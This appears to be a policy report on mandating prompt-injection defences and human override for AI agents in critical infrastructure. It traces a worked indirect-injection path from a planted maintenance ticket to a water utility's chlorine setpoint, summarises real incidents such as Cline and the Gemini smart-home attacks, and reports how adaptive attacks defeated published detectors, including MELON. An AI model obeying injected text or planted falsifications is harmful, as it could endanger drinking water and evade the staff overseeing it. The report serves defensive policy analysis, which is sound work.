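# Mandating prompt injection defences and human override for AI agents in critical infrastructure

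## AI agents in infrastructure control and the proposal to regulate them

Critical infrastructure consists of the systems that a country cannot do without for long, such as its water supply, power grid, railways and hospitals. The US government divides it into 16 sectors. Much of it depends on computers that control physical equipment, and operators (the organisations that run the infrastructure) have begun to connect AI agents to some of those computers. An AI agent is software built on an AI model, usually a large language model (LLM), that chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as searching a database, filing a work order or changing a setting on a machine.

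An AI agent used in infrastructure control creates two problems. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads, and the agent may follow them. The agent can also make mistakes, so people need a way to overrule it. Governments have published advice on both problems, most of it voluntary. In 2026 Jennifer Ewbank, a former senior official of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), argued in the HSToday article *Agentic AI Expands Critical Infrastructure Attack Surface Beyond Governance* that advice is no longer enough and that the US government should require protection against prompt injection and documented means of human override. Whether she is right depends a good deal on what the agents are connected to and what operators let them change.

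### Operational technology

Engineers call the computers that run physical equipment operational technology (OT), to distinguish them from the information technology (IT) used in offices. Under the definition used by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, OT is any programmable equipment that senses or changes something physical, together with the systems that manage such equipment. The definition covers industrial control, building management, fire control and door-access systems. It appears in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, representing seven countries in all.

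Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) handle most routine control in OT. A PLC is a rugged industrial computer that reads sensors, runs a short program and sets outputs many times a second. In chlorine dosing at a water treatment plant, for example, a control-room operator enters a target value, or setpoint, such as 1 milligram of chlorine per litre. The PLC compares the setpoint with the reading from a chlorine analyser, speeding up the dosing pump when the reading is low and slowing it down when the reading is high. Unless an engineer has programmed limits, the PLC does not check whether the setpoint is sensible, so anyone who can change it can change how much chlorine goes into the water.

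A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system sits above the PLCs. It gathers readings from many controllers, sometimes across a whole region, raises alarms and passes commands back down. Control-room operators use it through screens called human-machine interfaces. Refineries and other large plants often use a distributed control system for much the same purpose.

A safety instrumented system is separate from the control system, with its own sensors, logic and valves or switches. It brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. On a boiler, it might cut the fuel when the pressure gets too high, whatever the PLC is doing. An attacker or faulty agent that controls the PLC therefore does not automatically control the safety system. But many processes have no safety system, and those that exist guard only against the hazards their designers foresaw. For example,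 a chlorine level that stays slightly too low for a week may never trigger a shutdown.

### The Purdue levels

Engineers describe how these pieces fit together using the Purdue model, which Theodore Williams and colleagues at Purdue University developed in the early 1990s. It sorts an industrial company's machines into levels, from the physical equipment at the bottom to the corporate network at the top. The right-hand column below gives uses of AI listed by CISA and its partners, who treat levels 4 and 5 together.

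| Level | What sits there | Example at a water utility | AI uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Chlorine analyser | Source of training data for predictive models |
| 1 | Local controllers | PLC that drives the dosing pump | Small pre-trained models that spot local anomalies or balance loads |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | SCADA screen for the dosing system | Early warning of equipment trouble |
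| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Historian, the database that stores past readings | Maintenance forecasts; recommendations to control-room staff |
| 4 | Business systems of the site | Maintenance ticketing system | AI agents and LLMs that improve business processes; analysis of OT and IT data |
| 5 | Company-wide network | Corporate email | As for level 4 |

According to the agencies, predictive machine learning typically works at levels 0 to 3 and LLMs typically at levels 4 and 5, potentially on data exported from the OT network. An LLM in that position cannot operate a pump, but it becomes a concern for the physical process once someone builds a path from it back to the OT network. The agencies' table is a general description of both established and potential uses, dated December 2025, so it does not show how many operators have since built such a path.

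### Advising, proposing and writing

How much an agent can do to a plant depends on its permissions, and three degrees of authority cover most cases.

An advisory agent can only read data and talk to staff. Aquaspec, a product for water utilities, appears to be of this type. In Water Online's *Simplifying Complexity* (2026), its maker describes software that guides operators with clear actions for each shift, and reports that the US National Science Foundation put nearly $5 million into it in June 2025. The Dutch water research institute KWR has connected language models to EPANET, the standard software for modelling water networks. KWR's *From chatbots to agents* describes agents that run hydraulic simulations by themselves, acting on a model of the pipes rather than on the pipes themselves.

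An agent that proposes prepares a specific change, and a person must accept it before it is carried out, a rule called prior approval. *See It Work*, from the vendor XMPro, presents a team of four agents for chemical treatment. One proposes doses of alum and polymer, which make dirt clump together and settle out. Another checks each proposed dose against the plant's discharge permit, a permitted range and the condition of the analysers. This check is useful, but it is not prior approval because an agent, not a person, performs it.

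An agent with write access changes the setting itself.

The same model could give advice at one plant and write to the control system at another, so the product's label is a poor guide to what the agent can do. If an agent is instructed to ask before acting but its account on the SCADA system can change any setpoint, it has write access, whatever the vendor calls it. An agent is limited to proposing changes only when separate software holds each change until a person releases it.

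Operators may also move gradually from one degree of autonomy to the next. The software supplier Xylem Vue recommends that utilities start with advisory systems and automate more as trust grows, according to Water Today's *Human-AI integration is redefining digital water management operations* (2026). MIT Technology Review's *Pairing industrial AI autonomy and human control* (2026), sponsored by the industrial software company AVEVA, describes a shift from prior approval to write access within limits, in which staff spend less time approving routine actions one by one and more time setting those limits. AVEVA's product chief, Rob McGreevy, however, expects AI to work mostly in an advisory mode for the foreseeable future, with full autonomy only in narrow, highly repetitive tasks.

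### How close agents have come to the equipment

For *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (2024), Crichton, Ji and colleagues reviewed US federal reports and other literature on the finance, energy and water sectors. They found no explicit example of generative AI in operational technology (OT), and no current or near-term use of any kind of AI in the water sector's OT or IT. The finding on water is weak evidence that the sector wasn't using or planning to use AI, because the Environmental Protection Agency documents they used were dated and lacked detail.

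By late 2026 language models had changed settings on real industrial equipment, at least in research. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let LLM agents adjust setpoints on a plant that dries air for a test chamber at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. The plant consists of commercial chillers, heaters and drying equipment run by a programmable logic controller (PLC). Every command from an agent had to pass through one piece of software, which checked whether the setting was on the list allowed for that run, whether the new value was in the permitted range and whether a person had written to the plant recently. It then applied limits on the size of each step, the total change per hour and the time between changes. If a command passed, the software wrote the value and read it back. It logged both accepted and refused commands.

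The agents brought the controlled variable into its target band in 12 of 14 live runs. Fourteen runs on one air-drying plant are limited evidence of how agents would perform on a city's water supply, and a run that misses the band does not necessarily cause harm. Still, the experiment shows that an LLM agent can hold write access to working industrial equipment and usually reach its target. Joo and Kim also built their agents on open-weight models, which an operator can run on its own premises, so wanting to keep plant data inside its own network is not a major obstacle to using them. A related design, in *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), has one component translate raw PLC signals into descriptions of events, and agents with assigned roles respond to these with control commands.

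RLTune, the commercial product that acts most directly on equipment in the water sector, uses reinforcement learning for control rather than a language model. In reinforcement learning, software improves its choices using the results of earlier ones. WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization* describes the product, which the start-up RLCore launched in 2026. RLTune first learns from a year or two of a plant's records, then adjusts chemical doses, pump settings and blower speeds by itself, on top of the existing control system. Martha White, a co-founder, says staff have no time to change a dosing rate every five minutes. Using a simulation, RLCore predicts savings of 15% to 20% for one customer with a monthly power bill of about a quarter of a million dollars, though the company had no field data yet. The chief executive, Ganesh Rao, told WaterWorld,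 "We don't think the world is ready for a completely autonomous AI algorithm," and staff can always take manual control.

RLTune takes sensor values as input, not text, so an attacker could feed it false readings but could not inject a prompt. The same is true of the research agent in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026), which uses six counts of network packets to decide whether to reboot a live process after an intrusion. Ewbank pairs a legal duty to defend against prompt injection with a duty to provide human override, but only the override duty would apply to these two systems.

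It is unclear how common AI agents are in infrastructure control. In a 2026 Manufacturing Leadership Council survey cited by MIT Technology Review, 66% of manufacturers said they use or plan to use agentic AI in their operations, but that figure combines users with planners and covers factories. The gap between planning and using can be wide. In a vendor-sponsored survey reported in Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026), 87.7% of respondents were using, evaluating, piloting or planning AI for OT cybersecurity, and 7.9% had deployed it for multiple purposes. Cybersecurity tools mostly monitor networks, so these figures don't count agents that can change a setpoint either. *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026), the training institute SANS's announcement of an October 2026 survey session, lists among its subjects the exposure from cloud-connected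 AI systems "with write-back access to control systems". This suggests that such connections exist in the field, but the announcement includes no number.

Lack of skill is probably not keeping LLM agents away from the equipment. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton tested AI models in an isolated OT laboratory. The models met every objective in eight scenarios and went from a breach at the edge of the network to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. They acted as attackers, so the test does not measure how many operators use agents, but it suggests that a model can navigate industrial equipment that nobody prepared it for.

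### An example: the agent at a water utility

A water utility might install an LLM agent to help with chlorine dosing. The agent reads maintenance tickets written by staff and contractors, bulletins from equipment vendors, and plant data from the historian. Suppose a ticket records that the chlorine analyser has drifted and now reads too low. The PLC relies on that reading, so it is adding too much chlorine. An agent that connects the ticket with the dosing data could suggest a lower setpoint until a technician fixes the analyser, and might do so hours before a busy person noticed the problem.

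In one version of the example, the agent proposes the new setpoint and the control-room operator accepts or rejects it. In the other, the agent writes the setpoint to the SCADA system and the PLC acts on it at once. The setpoint matters because too little chlorine lets dangerous microbes survive and far too much makes the water harmful to drink.

The utility is invented, but its parts are plausible. RLTune already writes chemical doses, and a guest column in Water Online (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that notices a vibrating pump, checks the maintenance log and adjusts the flow setpoint. In Purdue terms, the utility's agent takes in text from level 4 and from outside the company, combines it with data from level 3, and produces a number that takes effect at levels 2 and 1. Language models have mostly stayed at the upper levels, but this agent would connect those levels to the lower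 ones.

### Ewbank's proposal

Ewbank was the CIA's deputy director for digital innovation from 2019 to early 2024. She is now a board member and strategic adviser, and sits on the editorial board of Homeland Security Today (HSToday), which published her article in the week of the 2026 RSA Conference, a large computer-security event. The proposal is her own. She addresses it to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and CISA, which is part of DHS, and notes that her views are not those of the US government.

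In an HSToday article, Ewbank asks DHS and CISA to replace voluntary guidance with mandatory minimum security requirements for AI agents in critical infrastructure. The requirements would be protections against prompt injection, documented human-override mechanisms for consequential decisions, audit logs of all autonomous actions, and isolation that limits the damage when an attacker compromises an agent. The water utility would have to guard against injected instructions in a vendor bulletin changing a setpoint, document how its staff can overrule a dosing decision, log every change the agent makes by itself, and keep an agent that handles chlorine from reaching, say, the pumps that fill the reservoirs.

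She would also require operators in the highest-consequence sectors to assess both how likely a compromise of their agents is and how much harm it would do. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found in December 2024 that DHS's guidance on risk assessment did not fully address those two factors. She would also give the federal agencies responsible for each of the 16 sectors explicit authority and money to assess agents and set their own standards, since a hospital and a power grid need different rules.

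Her argument rests largely on the speed of attacks. She cites a report by Booz Allen Hamilton, which, as she mentions, also sells defences against such attacks. According to the report, attackers in 2025 needed less than 30 minutes on average to get from their first foothold to other parts of a network, while defenders take days to detect an intrusion and weeks to patch. Her evidence on prompt injection is weaker. She calls the technique "no longer theoretical" and cites a 2025 espionage campaign in which, according to the AI company Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 targets. But the attackers ran the agent themselves and lied to it about the purpose of the work, rather than planting instructions in something a victim's own agent was reading. The campaign is therefore good evidence that agents speed up attacks, but it does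 little to show that operators' agents need protection from hidden text.

Ewbank also holds that all of this can be done under existing policy authority, without waiting for comprehensive legislation. That is hard to reconcile with her request that the sector agencies receive explicit authority. She also does not say how well a protection must work to count as one, or which decisions are consequential. For example, raising the chlorine setpoint from 1.0 to 1.1 milligrams per litre is routine on most days but may be consequential when the analyser is broken.

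## How prompt injection could reach a physical process

Protection against prompt injection, the first item on Ewbank's list, addresses a weakness in how language models process text. A language model works on a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It estimates how likely each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. When the chlorine agent at the water utility begins a task, its software joins the utility's instructions, the maintenance tickets, the vendor bulletins and the plant readings into one sequence, and any part of it can influence the model's output. Developers can put labels around the tickets and train the model to give labelled text less authority. But the labels are tokens too, and the training reduces the chance that the model will follow instructions in a ticket without eliminating it.

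### The comparison with SQL injection

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares this weakness with an older one. Programs use SQL to query databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a piece of SQL into, for example, the name field of a web form, and a badly written program passes it to the database as part of a command. The fix is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command and the name separately, so the database never treats the name as a command, whatever it contains. Developers adopted better methods only after a decade of break-ins, but SQL injection is now rare on websites.

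David C argues that prompt injection has no cure equivalent to the one for SQL injection. A database handles commands and data differently, but a language model only predicts the next token, so it has no internal boundary between the two to enforce. He sees "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. He advises designers to make attacks less likely and less harmful, and adds that a language model may be a poor choice for a system whose security cannot tolerate the remaining risk. If he is right, a law could sensibly require operators to limit the damage or to keep language models out of some jobs, but not to prevent every prompt injection.

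The utility also has a practical reason to let the tickets influence the agent. A database can store a name without acting on it, but the utility wants a ticket about a faulty analyser to change the agent's advice. An agent that disregarded its tickets would be safe from them but useless for this job. *PIPETTE* (2026), a paper on making agents more robust, describes the agent's task as ignoring the injected text while keeping the harmless data around it.

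### Four kinds of attack

Security researchers distinguish prompt injection from two other attacks on language models, and divide it into a direct and an indirect form.

| Attack | Who carries it out | Example at the water utility |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | Someone who writes requests to the agent | A contractor with a login tells the agent to disregard the utility's dosing rules |
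| Indirect prompt injection | Someone who writes text that the agent later reads | An outsider hides an instruction in a ticket or a vendor bulletin |
| Jailbreaking | A user who wants help that the model's developer trained it to refuse | An employee talks the agent into helping with sabotage |
| Data poisoning | Someone who corrupts the data that trains the model | A data supplier slips in records that present low chlorine as normal |

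This report follows *SEAL* (2026) in dividing prompt injection into direct and indirect. *SEAL* counts an agent's stored memories and the descriptions of its tools among the places where an attacker can hide text. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* lists data poisoning as a separate threat. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote that guidance with CISA and four other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

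Indirect injection is the main concern for infrastructure because the attacker needs no account on the agent and the staff who use it are honest. An agent can respond to a jailbreak by refusing the request, but it cannot do that when the control room's request is legitimate and the injected instruction is in one of the fifty tickets the agent reads.

A false ticket can also cause harm without containing any instruction. Suppose the chlorine analyser works properly, but someone files a ticket falsely claiming that it reads too low. An agent that believes the ticket will recommend less chlorine, as it should if the ticket were true. The water would then be as short of chlorine as if the ticket had contained a hidden instruction. But software that looks for hidden instructions would not detect the problem, and a legal duty worded around them might not cover it.

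### From the ticket to the dosing pump

An injected ticket can harm someone only if a condition holds at each of five steps. The steps are easier to follow for the version of the utility's agent that writes setpoints itself.

The attacker needs a way to put text where the agent will read it. That could be a contractor's stolen password or a public complaint form that the ticketing system copies into tickets. Machine-written records can also carry the attacker's text. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) studies attacks through security logs, which record what intruders do and therefore contain some text that intruders chose. If only vetted employees could write what the agent reads, an outsider would have to compromise one of them first.

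For the attack to work, the agent must load the ticket and the model must follow the instruction in it. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) points out that the attacker cannot control whether or when an agent reads planted text. The best large-scale evidence on whether models follow such instructions comes from a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). Its 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of them (about 3%) succeeded. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and also met set criteria for concealing the attack. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%.

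Those rates are low, but an attacker can try more than once. If each ticket had an independent 0.5% chance of working, the attacker would need about 140 tickets for an even chance of at least one success. At 8.5%, the attacker would need about eight. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists one wording will often resist a similar one, and somebody would probably notice 140 strange tickets. Participants in the competition could also see the whole conversation, which would help them refine an attack, while an outsider attacking a water utility could not.

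**The tool call.** The agent needs a tool that can change the setpoint, and any software between the agent and the SCADA system must let the new value through. In Joo and Kim's air-drying experiment, the safety layer rejected nine commands that exceeded the limit on cumulative change and one that exceeded the permitted step. Nobody was attacking those agents, so the rejected commands were ordinary misjudgements. The layer would not have stopped a harmful value within every limit. If the utility's agent can only propose changes, the control-room operator must also accept the proposal, and a drifting analyser is a believable reason to do so.

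**The controller.** The PLC must accept the value and act on it long enough to affect the process. *PLCBench* (2026), a study of agents that attackers run against PLCs, reports that a valid command can be irrelevant to the process, be overwritten by the control logic, or have too brief an effect to matter. A chlorine setpoint is an easier target than most because it is plainly relevant to the process and the PLC will hold even a harmful value unless an engineer has programmed limits.

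The dosing pump slows down and the chlorine level falls. This harms people only if the level stays low until under-treated water reaches them and that water contains dangerous microbes. Water already in the tanks and pipes gives the utility some time to respond. A working analyser will detect the fall, so a low-chlorine alarm should sound unless its threshold is below the new setpoint. Where a safety instrumented system exists, it may be a last barrier.

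A plant's design can protect against one kind of attack but not its opposite. The Secure Water Treatment testbed, a scaled-down plant for security research described in *Towards Systematically Deriving Defence Mechanisms from Functional Requirements of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), removes free chlorine late in the process. This step might remove an overdose of chlorine, but it would not help if the water had received too little disinfectant earlier.

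### The confused deputy

The attacker in this example reaches the SCADA system through the agent, which logs in with permissions that the utility gave it. Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy, in which someone with few privileges gets a more privileged program to act for them. The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate illustrates it with a purchasing agent that has broad access to an organisation's finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The logs look legitimate because a trusted account took every action. Likewise, the water utility's SCADA log would show an authorised account making a permitted change.

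Engineers can usually repair a confused deputy by making the program check on whose behalf it acts. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because they cannot reliably make that distinction. He suggests judging the possible harm by asking what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. By that test, an agent that can write any setpoint at the plant could do serious harm, while one that can only move the chlorine setpoint by a tenth of a milligram a day could do much less.

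An agent on the business network that cannot write to a controller can still affect a physical process if people or software closer to the equipment trust its output. For example, an agent at level 4 of the Purdue model might turn tickets into work orders that a technician carries out, or calculate a daily dosing plan that a program at level 3 imports. A firewall between the two levels offers little protection, because it lets files like the dosing plan through.

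Two papers on office IT describe the same problem. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) argues that the main security risk in network operations is that untrusted tickets and equipment readings can steer an agent with privileged tools. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026), which concerns agents that recommend responses to security alerts, adds that in OT the same recommendation can disconnect a sensor, trip a relay or stop a controller. A legal duty that covered only agents inside the OT network would therefore miss some that can affect the equipment. The duty would be better defined by where an agent's output goes.

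### Attacks on deployed agents

The closest real parallel to the planted ticket happened at Cline, a company that makes an AI coding tool. Cline says that in December 2025 it set up an agent based on Anthropic's Claude to sort the problem reports people file on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Any GitHub user could file a report, and the agent could run commands on its host computer. The security researcher Adnan Khan disclosed the flaw on 9 February 2026. Khan says in a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database that the tests used a copy of Cline's project, not the original.

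Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that an unknown attacker exploited the flaw eight days after its disclosure. The attacker published an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool that installed a separate AI agent, OpenClaw, on the machines of developers who updated over the next eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. Cline says that no malicious code reached any user, but those developers had not agreed to install OpenClaw, which had full access to their systems.

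Cline's sorting agent had no permission to change the company's source code. The attacker got from the agent to the published product by combining the injection with two more familiar weaknesses, a shared store of temporary files and poor handling of credentials. A utility's ticketing agent could likewise give an attacker a way in, even if nobody meant to connect it to the plant. The attacker would still have to reach the OT network and change something that mattered, and Cline's case doesn't show that those steps would work.

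*Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) describes attacks on Google's Gemini assistants that also produced a physical effect. Malicious text, which took effect when a user asked about emails, meetings or shared documents, made an assistant open the windows and switch on the boiler in an apartment. The attack took the same route as at the water utility, from outside text through an assistant and a tool to a device. But it was a demonstration in a home, where the assistant already had write access to the appliances and no engineer had put limits on them.

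Both kinds of evidence grew in 2026. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in different ways within ten days in July, one of them through Anthropic's browser agent, Claude for Chrome. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites that month with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. Criminals were evidently willing to plant text and wait for an agent to read it, at least where money was at stake.

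### Experiments with industrial tasks

Three experiments from 2026 bear more directly on infrastructure, though none of them planted text for an agent that controlled real equipment.

In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) tested five models on six kinds of industrial paperwork, including work orders written from sensor logs and technicians' notes. They attacked the models by hiding instructions in the source document or adding them to the end of the prompt. Across 3,000 trials, 65.1% of all attacks succeeded, as did 57.0% of those hidden in the document. Attacks succeeded 89.7% of the time on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, 55.8% on GPT-4o and 10.7% on a Claude Sonnet model. Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o are old by late 2026, so the overall rate probably exaggerates the danger to an operator that uses a current model, but it may be about right for one that runs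 a small, old model on its own premises.

Success also depended on the type of instruction. Attempts to override the original instructions never worked on the Claude model, but instructions to replace a true value with a false one worked 45% of the time. In the work-order task, such falsifications succeeded in 97% of trials across all models. Watson and colleagues suggest that falsifications look like the ordinary corrections users often ask for. This makes the chlorine example more worrying, because the attacker only needs the agent to believe something false about an analyser.

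*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) put teams of five LLM agents in charge of a simulated nuclear plant. Another language model played the attacker and sent the team up to ten messages per session, posing for example as a regulator, a manager or an equipment vendor. After each message, the attacker received a summary of what had happened. The attack succeeded if the plant lost one of six critical safety functions, such as removing heat from the core. When the researchers replayed the same 149 recorded attacks against four models, between 8.7% and 12.1% succeeded. Attacks generated afresh for each model succeeded in 37.5% of sessions against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 23.7% against GPT-5.4-mini.

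One of their attack types tests trust between agents. The attacker controlled an auxiliary agent whose output the team could consult, and tried to induce a high-impact action. The simulated plant lost a safety function in 28.1% of these sessions with GPT-5.4-mini and in 47.5% with Claude Haiku 4.5. These percentages are a poor forecast for a real plant because the simulator is a simplified text model with 14 process variables, both language models are small, and few real attackers could exchange ten messages with a control room and get a progress report after each one. They are still a good reason not to let an agent accept another agent's statement as confirmation.

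The most recent models did much better in a simulated power grid. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, asked three Claude 5.5 models to decide whether groups of solar installations could safely export more power. An attacker had falsified the readings from the solar equipment so that unsafe requests looked safe. The models could also check independent electricity meters, and usually did. None of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests pushed the voltage over its limit, whereas a simple script that relied on the falsified readings approved every request.

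Xia then added a note, supposedly from the company that manages the solar installations, saying that verification was not required. With the note, Haiku 5.5 approved 2 of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet 5.5 approved one after reading twelve meters in the wrong places, and Opus 5.5 approved none. These numbers are too small to rank the models. The note only discouraged an optional check and contained no request for an unsafe action. The false readings then led the agents to approve the unsafe requests.

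### No confirmed physical incident

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a prompt injection disrupting or damaging a physical process in critical infrastructure. This is only weak evidence that the risk is small, because few operators are known to have given language models a path to their equipment. Incidents could also go unrecognised. If an injection did cause a wrong setting, it might appear in the logs as a routine change by a trusted agent, and staff might attribute it to an ordinary mistake.

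Attackers also have easier ways in than prompt injection, since one who can reach a PLC directly does not need to trick an agent. Water Online's *SWAN Corner* discusses attacks on water utilities in 2026 that followed its author's warning about PLCs exposed to the internet. AI can help with this kind of attack too. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) links AI to a wave of attacks on utilities, and *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) covers a report that Claude could help hackers plan attacks on PLCs used by water utilities. In these cases, as in the 2025 espionage campaign that Ewbank cites, the attacker is using the AI, so protecting a utility's own agent would not stop the attack.

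## What counts as a defence against prompt injection

A law that requires operators to defend their agents against prompt injection has to specify which measures would satisfy it. An operator can try to stop the model from obeying injected instructions by choosing one trained to resist them, or by adding a filter that looks for them in incoming text. An operator can also assume that the model will sometimes obey, and design the agent so that the text it reads cannot determine its actions, give the agent fewer permissions, or have separate software reject dangerous settings. Another defence is to have a person approve actions beforehand, though its value depends on the person.

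Success rates for these measures mean little unless the reader knows how researchers attacked them. A static test uses a fixed set of known attacks, while in an adaptive test the attacker adjusts each new attempt to get round the defence. Researchers often use AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark with 629 attack cases and 97 office tasks in areas such as banking and messaging. Its built-in attacks are static.

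### Training the model to resist

A developer can train a model on examples of injected text, rewarding it for ignoring the injection and continuing with the user's task. Writing enough varied examples by hand is slow, so developers now use models to write them. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that OpenAI trained through self-play, in which one model looks for attacks that work while another learns to resist them.

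Recent models resist prompt injection much better than older ones. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports a test with Shade, an automated attack tool from the security company Gray Swan. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. It succeeded in 7.03% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.56% against Opus 5. At least one attempt against Opus 5 still worked in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Shade had learned its attacks on earlier models, so an attacker that practised on Opus 5 itself would probably do better.

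Anthropic also ran 1,130 attacks from a Gray Swan competition, selected because they tended to work on more than one model. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5, 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% against the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. Anthropic was testing its competitors' models alongside its own, but differences this large suggest that the choice of model matters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that it did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, though Anthropic adds that the new model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions.

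*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test, built at Google DeepMind because the best models now do so well on the common ones. Each of its 100 scenarios gives an agent tools from two unrelated fields and a task in one of them. For example, the agent books a tutoring session, and text in the booking confirmation tries to make it record a certain blood pressure and heart rate in a health log. The attack succeeds only if the agent calls the right tool with almost exactly the right values. Sixteen attacking agents work on each scenario in eight teams, sharing notes, their best attempts and a total of 320 tries.

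The strongest attacker in the study was Gemini 4 Argon. A copy of the same model withstood its first 150 attempts in 87% of scenarios and all 320 in 66%. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood all 320 in 10% of scenarios, and three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, did so in 1% each. Weaker Gemini models, given 150 attempts, almost never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon. A utility's agent can therefore become easier to hijack when attackers obtain a better model, even if nothing at the utility has changed.

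Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's defences outside the model, so a complete product should do better than these figures. They also chose injected actions that are harmless in themselves, which makes the test harder because a model cannot resist simply by recognising a harmful request. This matches the chlorine agent's situation, since changing a setpoint is part of its normal work. Given the results for open-weight models, an operator that runs one on its own premises, as Joo and Kim did, would have to rely almost entirely on other defences.

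### Filters and detectors

A detector is usually a small model that reads a ticket before the agent does and flags text that looks like an injected instruction. Some products also check the agent's outgoing tool calls. Other defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special tokens and tells the model to focus more on it. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text.

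A defence called MELON runs the agent twice. The second time, it replaces the user's request with a harmless request to summarise the text the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from that text and not from the user, so MELON reports an attack.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. Ten were designed to stop prompt injection and two mainly to stop jailbreaking. One method was a search in which a language model kept rewriting the injections that had come closest to working. Another used reinforcement learning to train a model to write injections. More than 500 people also took part in an online competition to break the defences. The table gives the results of the automated attacks on the ten prompt injection defences.

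| Defence | Type | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching | Changes to the prompt | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Training | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detector | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret test task that an injection should disrupt | Every case tested |
| MELON | Second run with a different request | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked |

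Static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. An operator that chose one of these defences because of its published score would have had far less protection than it thought.

The successful attacks help explain why detection is hard. One that got past Protect AI's detector looked like a note about company policy and told the agent to log each rescheduled meeting by deleting a tracking file. Genuine office notes read much the same way, so a detector strict enough to catch this one would also block many genuine ones. Similarly, at the water utility, a detector that blocked every ticket recommending less chlorine would hide a real analyser fault from the agent. The attack on MELON was simpler. The injected text told any system that was only writing a summary to ignore the instruction, so the second run showed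 no sign of the attack.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, in tests of detectors, let them see the detector's confidence score after each attempt. Few people attacking a water utility would have either advantage. The researchers still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. Their percentages come from tests of models and products from 2025 and earlier, so they are a poor guide to current ones, but they are still a good reason to distrust scores from static tests.

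Anthropic's newer detectors, which it calls probes, reduce successful attacks even on a model that already resists most of them. With probes switched on, Shade's success rate against Opus 5 fell from 0.56% to 0.18% of attempts, and it broke 4 scenarios instead of 13. For tasks in a web browser, Anthropic combined the probes with a second filter that blocks dangerous actions. It ran attacks by professional testers ten times in each of 129 scenarios. The attacks worked in 11 scenarios without the safeguards and in none with them. This is a strong result, although zero successes in 1,290 attempts cannot rule out a true success rate of about 0.2%.

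### Separating the plan from the text

A different approach is to design the agent so that injections can do little harm even when they fool the model. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The designs follow this principle to different degrees.

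| Pattern | How it works | What a malicious ticket could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, because the model never reads it |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted text | Change a value in a planned call, such as the new setpoint |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each ticket and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Cause a wrong answer for that ticket |
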